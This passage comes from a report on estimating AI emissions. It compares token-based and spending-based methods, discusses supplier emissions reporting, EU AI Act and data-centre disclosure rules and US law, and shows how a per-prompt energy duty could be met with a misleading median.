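To estimate the emissions from spending, Llopis-Garcia converts the $525 to €465, corrects for inflation since 2019 and multiplies by an average for computer services:

465 × 0.814 × 0.1181 = 44.7 kg

(That average is for Austria, because Llopis-Garcia could not retrieve a verified American one.)

The published factors also allow other versions of the same calculation:

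| Calculation for the same 120 million tokens | Emissions | Relative to first row |
|---|---|---|
| Llopis-Garcia's token method | 5.4 kg | 1 |
| Same, US East grid (304 g/kWh) | 3.6 kg | 0.7 |
| Same, Swedish grid (38 g/kWh) | 0.9 kg | 0.2 |
| Same, small model class | 1.6 kg | 0.3 |
| Same, largest model class | 20.4 kg | 3.8 |
| Same, with average instead of best server settings | 15.0 kg | 2.8 |
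| Bistline and colleagues' factors, world-average grid, with training | 44.7 kg | 8.3 |
| Spending | 44.7 kg | 8.3 |

The choice of method matters most, since either alternative raises the result more than eightfold. (The two totals of 44.7 kg match by coincidence.) Within Llopis-Garcia's token method, the assumed model class can change the result by a factor of almost 13, while the grid can change it by a factor of 6 across the regions that Llopis-Garcia lists, from Sweden to Singapore.

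The spending-based estimate would be 44.7 kg wherever the servers were. If OpenAI halved its price, the estimate would also halve, even if electricity use stayed the same.

### Why the factors disagree

Most of the gap between the two token methods comes from their electricity estimates. For the 120 million tokens, Llopis-Garcia's factors give 10 kWh and Bistline and colleagues' factors give 63 kWh.

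Bistline and colleagues start from Google's 0.24 Wh for a median Gemini prompt and assume that it covers about 500 tokens, or 0.48 Wh per 1,000. They also assume that writing a token takes three times as much energy as reading one. Their values reproduce Google's figure exactly if the 500 tokens are 375 of input and 125 of output, but Google has never published a token count. If the median prompt and its answer totaled 1,210 tokens, as in the short chat exchange that Llopis-Garcia uses for Tier 2b, the energy per token would be less than half their estimate. Bistline and colleagues also multiply by a PUE, although Google's 0.24 Wh already includes the building's overhead.

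Llopis-Garcia's factors are probably too low. Llopis-Garcia assumes that the supplier runs its servers at the most efficient benchmark setting that still gives each user 20 tokens a second. For the short chat exchange, this gives 0.10 Wh with a mid-size model, well below Google's 0.24 Wh. Llopis-Garcia acknowledges that the result for such models is more likely to be too low than too high, and that nobody has tested the method against a metered service.

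The outside estimates for GPT-4o discussed earlier give results between those of the two frameworks. Generating 30 million output tokens would use 18 kWh at Epoch AI's 0.6 Wh per 1,000 answer tokens, or 42 kWh at Jegham and colleagues' 1.4 Wh. Both estimates assume shorter prompts than in this example, so the true figure could be somewhat higher.

The frameworks also treat the other components differently:

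| | Llopis-Garcia | Bistline and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Idle machines | Adds 10%, based on Google's measurement | No separate term; Google's 0.24 Wh includes them |
| Hardware | 3,972 kg per eight-GPU server, over 5 years | 164 kg per GPU, over 4 years |
| Training, mid-size model | 2,040 tonnes over 695 trillion tokens | 10,000 tonnes over 100 trillion tokens, for any model |
| Failed runs and experiments | Separate line | Not counted |

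Llopis-Garcia assigns about three times as much hardware carbon to each GPU as Bistline and colleagues do, but much less to each token, because the carbon is spread over more tokens. Bistline and colleagues assume each GPU processes 2.4 billion tokens a year, while Llopis-Garcia's benchmark speeds imply at least 12 times as many.

The weakest input to the training estimate is the number of tokens a model serves in its lifetime. Llopis-Garcia derives it from OpenAI's statement that GPT-5-Codex served over 40 trillion tokens in its first three weeks, and assumes that this rate lasts a year. At that rate, a model would take less than two months to serve the 100 trillion tokens that Bistline and colleagues assume for its lifetime, though a popular coding model's launch may be a poor guide to other models. In Bistline and colleagues' example, training's share of the total is 83% if the model serves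 10 trillion tokens and 5% if it serves 1,000 trillion.

That example is a financial company that spends $100,000 on 17.6 billion tokens:

| Tier | Location-based emissions |
|---|---|
| Spend | 13.4 tonnes |
| Activity, simplified | 9.1 tonnes |
| Activity, detailed | 5.4 tonnes |
| Provider | 4.5 tonnes |

The Provider Tier here uses Google's Gemini figure for an unnamed model, and the detailed Activity Tier takes its energy values from the same figure, so its estimate doesn't rest on better energy data. By the published factors, nearly all of the last drop in the estimate comes from no longer multiplying by a PUE of 1.45. The 5.4 tonnes also include 1.8 tonnes for training, although Bistline and colleagues recommend reporting training separately. Llopis-Garcia's factors for a mid-size model on the US East grid would give about 0.5 tonnes for the same tokens.

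### What suppliers provide

The three largest cloud providers give customers emissions reports, but none gives energy or emissions per token. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, launched its Sustainability console in March. It shows location-based and market-based emissions by region, service and scope. AWS says the console uses the same data and method as its older Customer Carbon Footprint Tool, which it scheduled to retire on 30 June 2026. Trellis' *Amazon opens up its cloud emissions data* (2026) points out that the console has no metrics specific to Amazon's AI services. Llopis-Garcia notes that the console names only three services, for computing, storage and content delivery, and groups everything else as "Other".

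Microsoft's Emissions Impact Dashboard, which Microsoft will retire in March 2027, reports emissions by subscription. Its replacement, Azure Carbon Optimization, reports them by individual resource but not by AI model. Google Cloud's Carbon Footprint tool comes closest to model-level reporting because it lists the Gemini API and Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI applications, as separate products. A customer could divide those emissions by its own token count to get a rough average across all the models it had used. However, Bistline and colleagues note that Google's published method has no allocation step specific to AI.

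Bistline and colleagues also list the data customers should request from suppliers. The essential items are the model family, the energy per 1,000 tokens, the serving region, and emissions per million tokens by both the location-based and market-based methods. They argue that disclosure would benefit suppliers too, since outside estimates tend to be too high. Their own default values may be too high, but Llopis-Garcia's factors for small and mid-size models are lower than every published per-query figure in the paper's comparison.

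### Large sources and small differences

These inventories are accurate enough to identify large sources of emissions. The 200-person firm also has 50 ChatGPT Enterprise users, who send 18,000 messages a year. Llopis-Garcia estimates that these messages cause 3.1 kg of emissions, which brings the firm's total from tokens to 8.5 kg. In a second example, fifty developers use coding agents that cost $150 to $250 per person per month. They use 216 billion tokens a year, which cause 2.1 tonnes of emissions with a mid-size model, about 250 times the firm's total. Even if either estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, the coding agents would still be the larger source.

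(The estimate for the agents depends heavily on cached text, which makes up about 91% of their tokens. Llopis-Garcia writes that no published measurement of its energy exists and assumes a sixth of the energy of new input. Cho and colleagues' tests of coding agents found 4 to 8%.)

But an inventory that mixes spending-based and token-based estimates can mislead a firm about which source emits the most. The same firm pays €8,000 for Notion, office software with AI features. The spending-based estimate for the whole subscription is 769 kg, 90 times the firm's token-based total. Most of this gap may come from the difference in methods, and the invoice doesn't show how much of the subscription is for AI. Llopis-Garcia therefore keeps the two figures separate.

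The calculation also shows what information to request when negotiating with a supplier. Knowing the serving region would remove a sixfold uncertainty in the GPT-4o example. The model's size would establish its class, and its energy use per token would replace most of the assumptions.

Small differences between suppliers' estimated emissions mean very little. Two vendors' mid-priced models get the same emissions factor if neither discloses a size, however different their real energy use. If one model's price puts it in a higher class, its estimated emissions rise nearly fourfold. Llopis-Garcia warns that such a difference is not evidence of a difference in actual emissions. Moving to a cheaper tier from the same vendor is a safer basis for claiming a reduction, though the size of the reduction remains uncertain.

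New benchmark data or a new grid factor can lower a company's reported emissions from one year to the next even if its use of AI stays the same. Llopis-Garcia recommends disclosing this as a change of method. Moving requests to Sweden would also lower the emissions in the company's inventory, but the effect on the power system would depend on which power stations met the extra demand there, and that can't be predicted from annual averages.

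### Why both methods are needed

The location-based and market-based methods can give very different results. According to Bistline and colleagues, Meta reports that training Llama 3.3 emitted 11,390 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent by the location-based method and zero by the market-based method, because of its renewable electricity purchases. Spread over 100 trillion tokens, the location-based figure would add 13.7 kg to the emissions from the 120 million tokens in the example.

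A customer who sees only the zero can't tell how much electricity the training used, since a run ten times as large could also be reported as zero. The 11,390-tonne figure alone doesn't show that Meta bought clean electricity. If one developer reports only a figure that counts such purchases and another reports only a figure that ignores them, the two can't be meaningfully compared.

(The 11,390 tonnes probably cover more than Llama 3.3. They are exactly the sum of Meta's figures for three Llama 3.1 models, which Llopis-Garcia lists as 420, 2,040 and 8,930 tonnes. Meta also reports 7.0 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.3. At 700 watts per GPU, that is 4.9 GWh, so 11,390 tonnes would require a grid four times as carbon-intensive as Poland's.)

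The GHG Protocol requires companies to report Scope 2 emissions using both location-based and market-based methods. Its rules do not currently allow market-based methods for Scope 3, according to its *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026), so Llopis-Garcia uses only location-based grid averages. Bistline and colleagues still recommend reporting both for Scope 3, to reward suppliers that buy clean electricity. They want those suppliers to disclose how they divide that electricity among their products. Otherwise a supplier could assign all of its clean electricity to its AI service and report almost no emissions for that service without buying more.

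### The Scope 2 revision

The GHG Protocol is also revising the Scope 2 rules that suppliers use to calculate their market-based figures. Companies can currently match clean electricity to their consumption over a year, so solar power generated at midday can count towards a data centre's use at night. A proposal that went to public consultation in October 2025 would require them to match it hour by hour. Suppliers that now report almost no market-based emissions might then have to report more.

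OneStop ESG reported that 70% of the 909 respondents on hourly matching gave it little or no support, and that only 12% of companies were in favour. In July 2026, GHG Protocol (2026) announced that it was exploring several reporting approaches in response. Trellis reported that the GHG Protocol's working group was due to reconvene in September to reconcile the comments.

The revision will become part of a single corporate standard, developed jointly with ISO. A consultation draft is planned for the second quarter of 2027 and the final standard for the fourth quarter of 2028. One proposal would let companies report physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of their own climate actions in three separate statements. This could let customers include a supplier's clean-energy contracts in their reports without counting them in the physical total. Llopis-Garcia adds that the Scope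 3 working group is discussing cloud and AI services but has published no draft rules for them.

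## Disclosure rules in the European Union and the United States

Customers who estimate their emissions from AI have to guess the model's size, its energy per token and the region it is served from. The supplier knows all three, but neither the European Union nor the United States requires it to publish them. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document the energy use of their models, but only regulators can request that documentation. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres to report their total electricity and water use, but not their use by model. The US has no federal equivalent of either law.

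### Energy in the AI Act

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Le Chat, to keep technical documentation. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, Annex XI requires this documentation to include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". If the consumption is unknown, the provider may estimate it from the computing resources used.

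The annex doesn't specify whether the energy item covers training, inference or both. The preceding item covers only the computing resources used to train the model. The energy item has no such limit, so read literally it could include inference. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) describes the duty as covering both training and operations. But a provider first draws up the documentation around the time it releases a model, when hardly anyone has used it, and the permission to base the energy figure on computing resources fits training better.

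Providers must show the documentation on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Companies that build products on a model receive different information, listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, which doesn't include energy. The duty therefore doesn't require providers to give energy information directly to the public or to customers preparing an emissions inventory.

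Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The exemption matters little for inference, because outsiders can run these models and measure their energy use. But the energy used to train them stays unknown unless the developer discloses it.

The annex prescribes no method for the estimate, and the choice of method can change the result severalfold. Suppose a provider trained a model with 10²⁵ operations on H100s, each of which can perform 989 trillion operations per second:

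GPU-hours = operations ÷ (peak speed × share of peak speed reached × 3,600)

If the provider assumes 40% of peak speed and 700 watts per GPU, training takes 7.0 million GPU-hours and uses 4.9 GWh. If it assumes 25% of peak speed and 1,500 watts per GPU, to include the server and the building, the result is about 17 GWh, and the annex does not rule out either estimate.

### The Code of Practice form

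Most of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025 that providers can follow to show they comply with the Act. In its transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories commit to drawing up the documentation and keeping it up to date, and the chapter includes a form for doing so.

On the form, providers report the energy used for training in megawatt-hours and describe how they arrived at the figure. For inference, they report only the number of arithmetic operations in a benchmark task, along with the task and the hardware. A regulator can't work out from this how much electricity an answer takes, because the electricity used per operation depends on how close the chips run to their peak speed.

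The form also lets a provider leave out the training energy if it can't estimate it because a hardware or computing supplier hasn't provided critical information, though the provider must state what is missing. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, called this exemption a loophole (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). He later complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's own institutions, arguing that the exemption violates the Act's binding text and makes the disclosure duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

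His first point is strong. When energy use has not been measured, the annex allows providers to estimate it from computing resources, which they are separately required to document. A provider that has documented those resources should nearly always be able to produce a rough energy figure.

The Commission had told Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend it (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, 2026). Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*, 2026). She asked the Commission to address the energy complaint and explain why it couldn't assess individual parts of the Code. She could not compel the Commission to act, but when she closed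 the inquiry in October, she encouraged it to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

### Methods still to come

Article 40 of the Act requires the Commission to request technical standards on energy. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *Energy and resource efficiency* explains that the standards bodies have not yet delivered them, so the detailed documentation requirements remain undefined. The request covers the energy that high-risk AI systems use over their lifetime, but for general-purpose models it mentions only energy-efficient development. The finished standards might therefore not cover the electricity a chatbot uses in service.

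The Commission can also set measurement methods through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. In spring 2026 it consulted developers for a study on how to measure AI's energy use and emissions. The consultation covered training and inference, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, and the results are meant to inform a measurement framework and possibly an energy and emissions label for AI. Arcep, the French telecoms regulator, had already supported work on a common framework (Arcep, 2025).

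The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, but these mainly concerned the timetable for high-risk systems.

### What data centres report

The EU's other set of rules is based on data centres' metered electricity use. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which implements the Energy Efficiency Directive, requires every data centre with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report to a European database. The first reports were due in September 2024. Since 2025, reports for the previous calendar year have been due by 15 May. Operators file a separate report for each site.

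The indicators include the site's total energy use, the part supplied by backup generators, and the energy used by the computing equipment, normally metered at the backup power system that feeds it. Operators also report water use, waste heat and renewable energy. Unlike most published AI figures, these are measurements with a defined boundary. But they cover whole data centres and don't show how much electricity is used for AI, let alone for a particular model. In a colocation data centre, where customers install their own servers, the operator may not know what the servers are used for.

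In the EU database, the public can see only totals for each country and for the EU. The directive requires member states to make operators publish information about their data centres, except for trade secrets. But the regulation requires the Commission and the member states to keep each site's figures in the database confidential, so anyone who wants them has to get them from the operator.

Compliance has also been poor. Only half of the roughly 770 data centres that had to report in 2026 did so, a Commission official told reporters (Mereu, 2026, *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*).

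### An A-to-G label for buildings

On 21 September 2026 the European Commission published its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), which adds a public label for each site. The European Parliament and the Council then had two months to scrutinise the rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026).

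The law firm Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July draft. Under the draft, each data centre gets two grades from A to G, one for PUE and one for water use per kWh of computing. The label also shows energy sources, grid flexibility and readiness to reuse waste heat. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027.

| Draft classes | A | G |
|---|---|---|
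| PUE | 1.15 or less | Above 1.90 |
| Water | 0.10 L/kWh or less | Above 1.00 L/kWh |

Google's averages show how far the two grades can diverge. A PUE of 1.09 would earn an A, while 1.15 litres per kWh would earn a G. (The comparison is rough, because the draft counts water taken in and Google's figure counts water consumed, which is lower.)

A PUE grade can also get worse when a data centre saves electricity. Suppose the computing equipment at a site uses 100 GWh a year and the overhead is 15 GWh, for a PUE of 1.15 and an A. Better software does the same work with 50 GWh, and the overhead falls to 10 GWh. The site's total drops from 115 to 60 GWh, but its PUE rises to 1.20, which is a B in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026). Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticises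 the March draft for not addressing the efficiency of the computing equipment. The Commission must review the scheme by the end of 2028 and may consider adding indicators of that efficiency.

Another problem, which Mereu raises, is that a site running on coal or gas at night could still earn a good rating by buying enough renewable-energy certificates to cover its annual use. The July draft partly addresses this with a second indicator, for certificates from new plants matched in time to the site's consumption. Readers could compare the two indicators, but companies will presumably advertise the better one.

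Because labels only provide information, the Commission is also preparing minimum standards. Mereu lists the options under consultation until 14 December 2026, including a PUE below 1.5 for existing data centres by 2030, at most 0.4 litres of water per kWh, and 100% renewable energy. The Commission plans to propose the standards in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). Mereu expects them to bind from that quarter, but binding rules will come after the proposal.

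### The United States

No US federal law requires AI developers to report the energy use of their models. The main official figures for data centres come from a report that Congress ordered in the Energy Act of 2020. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published it in December 2024, estimating that data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity, and would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. Like the IEA, the laboratory based its estimates on server shipments rather than operators' meter readings.

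In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, used an emergency procedure to start a compulsory survey of electricity use in a related industry, cryptocurrency mining. Miners sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the data it had received.

Records from electricity companies won't supply the missing data either, because some of the electricity will never pass through the public grid. Developers of roughly 30% of planned US data-centre capacity intend to generate power on site, nearly three quarters of it from natural gas, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*.

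| Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Act of 2020 (federal) | National estimates of data-centre energy use | Enacted |
| Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2024 (federal) | A study, measurement standards and voluntary reporting for AI | Failed: lapsed in January 2025 |
| Clean Cloud Act of 2025 (federal) | Annual data-centre electricity reports, and fees on emissions | Pending: lapses in January 2027 unless passed |
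| California SB 253 (2023) | Emissions of companies with revenue above $1 billion | Enacted, challenged in court |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Safety frameworks and incident reports from AI developers, but not energy | Enacted |
| California AB 93 (2025) | Data-centre water use | Failed: vetoed in October 2025 |
| Texas SB 6 (2025) | Connection requests from very large electricity users | Enacted |

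SB 253 may be the disclosure rule that matters most for AI companies. Based on their revenue, it should cover OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which had published a sustainability report by early 2026. The law requires companies to report Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions from 2026 and Scope 3 emissions from 2027. Both companies rent much of their computing, so a large part of their emissions should appear only in the Scope 3 reports. Even then, the reports will give company-wide totals, with no figures for individual models or tasks.

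The Texas law addresses the flood of connection requests described earlier. New users of 75 MW or more have to tell the local utility if they are making a similar request elsewhere in the state, which helps planners avoid counting one data centre several times.

### What companies disclose without a duty

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average was about 41 points, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Part of the fall may reflect new indicators and newly added companies, but most of the companies scored in both years also lost points. Meta's score fell by 29 and OpenAI's by 14.

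Nine indicators cover computing, including the energy and environmental impact of building a model, and computing is among the topics on which companies disclose least. Some companies have become less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that training its model used 570,000 to 760,000 kWh and emitted 2 to 300 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, but in 2025 it published neither figure. The carbon range also needed more detail, because its upper end is 150 times its lower end, although the energy estimate varies by only a third. Two tonnes imply about 3 g of CO₂ equivalent per kWh and 300 tonnes imply at least 395 g, so the two figures are probably based on different accounting methods or very different grids.

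The index is a poor measure of how open companies are about inference. Its energy indicators cover building models, so a company gains little by publishing the energy used per answer. Mistral published its life-cycle assessment in 2025, yet its score fell by 37 points and it ranked among the three lowest scorers. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where it is weakest.

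### Who wants what published

In *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), Luccioni, Gamazaychikov, Alves da Costa and Strubell argue for public environmental data on individual models. They found that 84% of use in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many companies' models, went to models with no environmental disclosure. Without this data, journalists and policymakers rely on old or unsuitable numbers. The best-known example is the 3 Wh estimate for a ChatGPT query. The policy brief *Beyond the Energy Efficiency Directive* also attributes gaps in knowledge partly to companies restricting access to their data.

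Elsworth and colleagues at Google want other companies to use a measurement boundary as wide as theirs, because a chip-only figure doesn't reflect a company's improvements to the rest of the system. Luccioni and Gamazaychikov's AI Energy Score instead uses a narrow boundary and standard hardware, and converts the results to star ratings for buyers. The Commission's possible AI label would presumably need a similar test.

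A further group cares more about location than about models. The European Commission writes in its *Strategic Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in the Energy Sector* (2026) that network operators need timely information on data-centre projects to plan investments. Digitalisation World's *EU Data centre labels and why transparency is just the start* objects that the draft label grades water use on one scale for the whole EU, although water is scarcer in southern Spain than in Amsterdam. The technology industry association CCIA makes a similar complaint, judging by the title of Peters (2026), *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*.

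There are also reasons to limit disclosure. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* favours disclosure but accepts that batch sizes, hardware utilisation and the number of tokens a model serves are commercially sensitive. A competitor could use them to work out a rival's costs. Figures also age quickly. Google's median energy use per prompt, for example, fell 33-fold in a year. An outdated figure can mislead as badly as no figure, although requiring companies to date and update their figures would solve much of that problem.

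### Four uses for the figures

A company choosing a model needs figures for each model and task, measured the same way. Public figures of the kind Luccioni and colleagues want would be most useful. Star ratings can show large differences between models, but a test that runs one request at a time can misrank models for a busy service. Google's broad measurement boundary gives a closer estimate of the electricity a purchase causes, but a single median for the whole Gemini app doesn't help a company choose between two Gemini models. Labels for whole buildings don't help either, because many models can share a building.

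Grid planners need to know how many megawatts a site will draw at its peak, where, and from when, so a per-prompt figure is nearly useless to them. The EU database holds annual energy use by site, but electricity used in January doesn't have to be reported until May of the following year, and a published total for Germany doesn't show how much of the load is in Frankfurt. Confidentiality is a poor objection to giving network operators the data they need, because they can receive it without publishing it.

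Checking a climate claim requires the electricity use, the data centre's location, and both the location-based and market-based carbon figures. A wide measurement boundary is not enough, since Google's carbon figure for Gemini had one of the widest available but left out the location-based result, which was almost three times as high. The site label helps if it shows time-matched certificates separately, but a star rating based on energy does not measure carbon emissions.

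People protecting a watershed need to know how much water each site uses in each season. The label would publish a water grade for each site across the EU for the first time, but the grade is based on water use relative to the energy used by the site's computers. A data centre whose computers use 1 TWh a year can take 100 million litres and still earn an A, while one using 20 GWh could get a G for 22 million litres. A site with dry cooling would also earn an A, even if the power stations supplying it consume a lot of water from the same river basin. Monthly totals for each site, with the source of the water, would be far more useful, while per-prompt figures add almost nothing.

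### How to satisfy a per-prompt duty with a flattering median

Suppose a law required every provider to publish the energy of its typical prompt. An invented service handles a billion requests a day:

| Kind of request | Number per day | Energy each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answers | 800 million | 0.2 Wh | 160 MWh |
| Reasoning answers | 150 million | 4 Wh | 600 MWh |
| Agent tasks | 50 million | 100 Wh | 5,000 MWh |
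| All | 1,000 million | Mean 5.76 Wh | 5,760 MWh |

The median is 0.2 Wh, so the provider can truthfully publish a figure 29 times lower than the mean. Readers will then multiply that figure to estimate the energy used by many requests. Garland and Heneghan quote a Washington Post article that compares a median query with one second of microwave use and concludes that 100 questions use roughly as much energy as heating a burrito. For this service, multiplying the median by 100 gives 20 Wh, but 100 requests would use 576 Wh on average.

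The provider can lower the median further without saving any electricity. Chat services make small automatic calls, for example to title a conversation or suggest a reply. If the provider adds 1.2 billion of these at 0.02 Wh each and counts them as prompts, the median falls tenfold to 0.02 Wh, while total electricity use rises by 24 MWh. Publishing the mean wouldn't fully prevent this, because the mean would also fall, from 5.76 to 2.63 Wh.

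Only the total moves in the right direction. A duty that can't be met this way would need several fields:

| Field | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| A task defined as everything one user instruction sets off | Counting small automatic calls as prompts |
| Mean, median and 95th percentile for each kind of task | Hiding heavy requests behind the median |
| Number of tasks of each kind, and total electricity | Leaving out agents or video |
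| Separate figures for accelerators, host, idle machines and overhead | Reporting only busy chips |
| Average numbers of new, cached and written tokens | Passing off short answers as typical |
| Model version and measurement period | Quoting last year's figure, or crediting a model switch to efficiency |
| Region, with both carbon accounts | Reporting zero emissions through certificates alone |

The first three fields allow a simple check:

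total electricity = sum over kinds of task of (number of tasks × mean energy)

If the two sides don't match, the provider has left something out. An auditor could also compare the total with the buildings' metered electricity use, which European operators already have to record.

Companies will most want to keep the number of tasks confidential, since it reveals their market share. They could report the counts to the AI Office in confidence, as they already can with other documentation, and publish only the average electricity use for each kind of task and its share of the total. For the invented service, readers would learn that agent tasks use 100 Wh on average and account for 87% of the electricity, but not how many people use the service.
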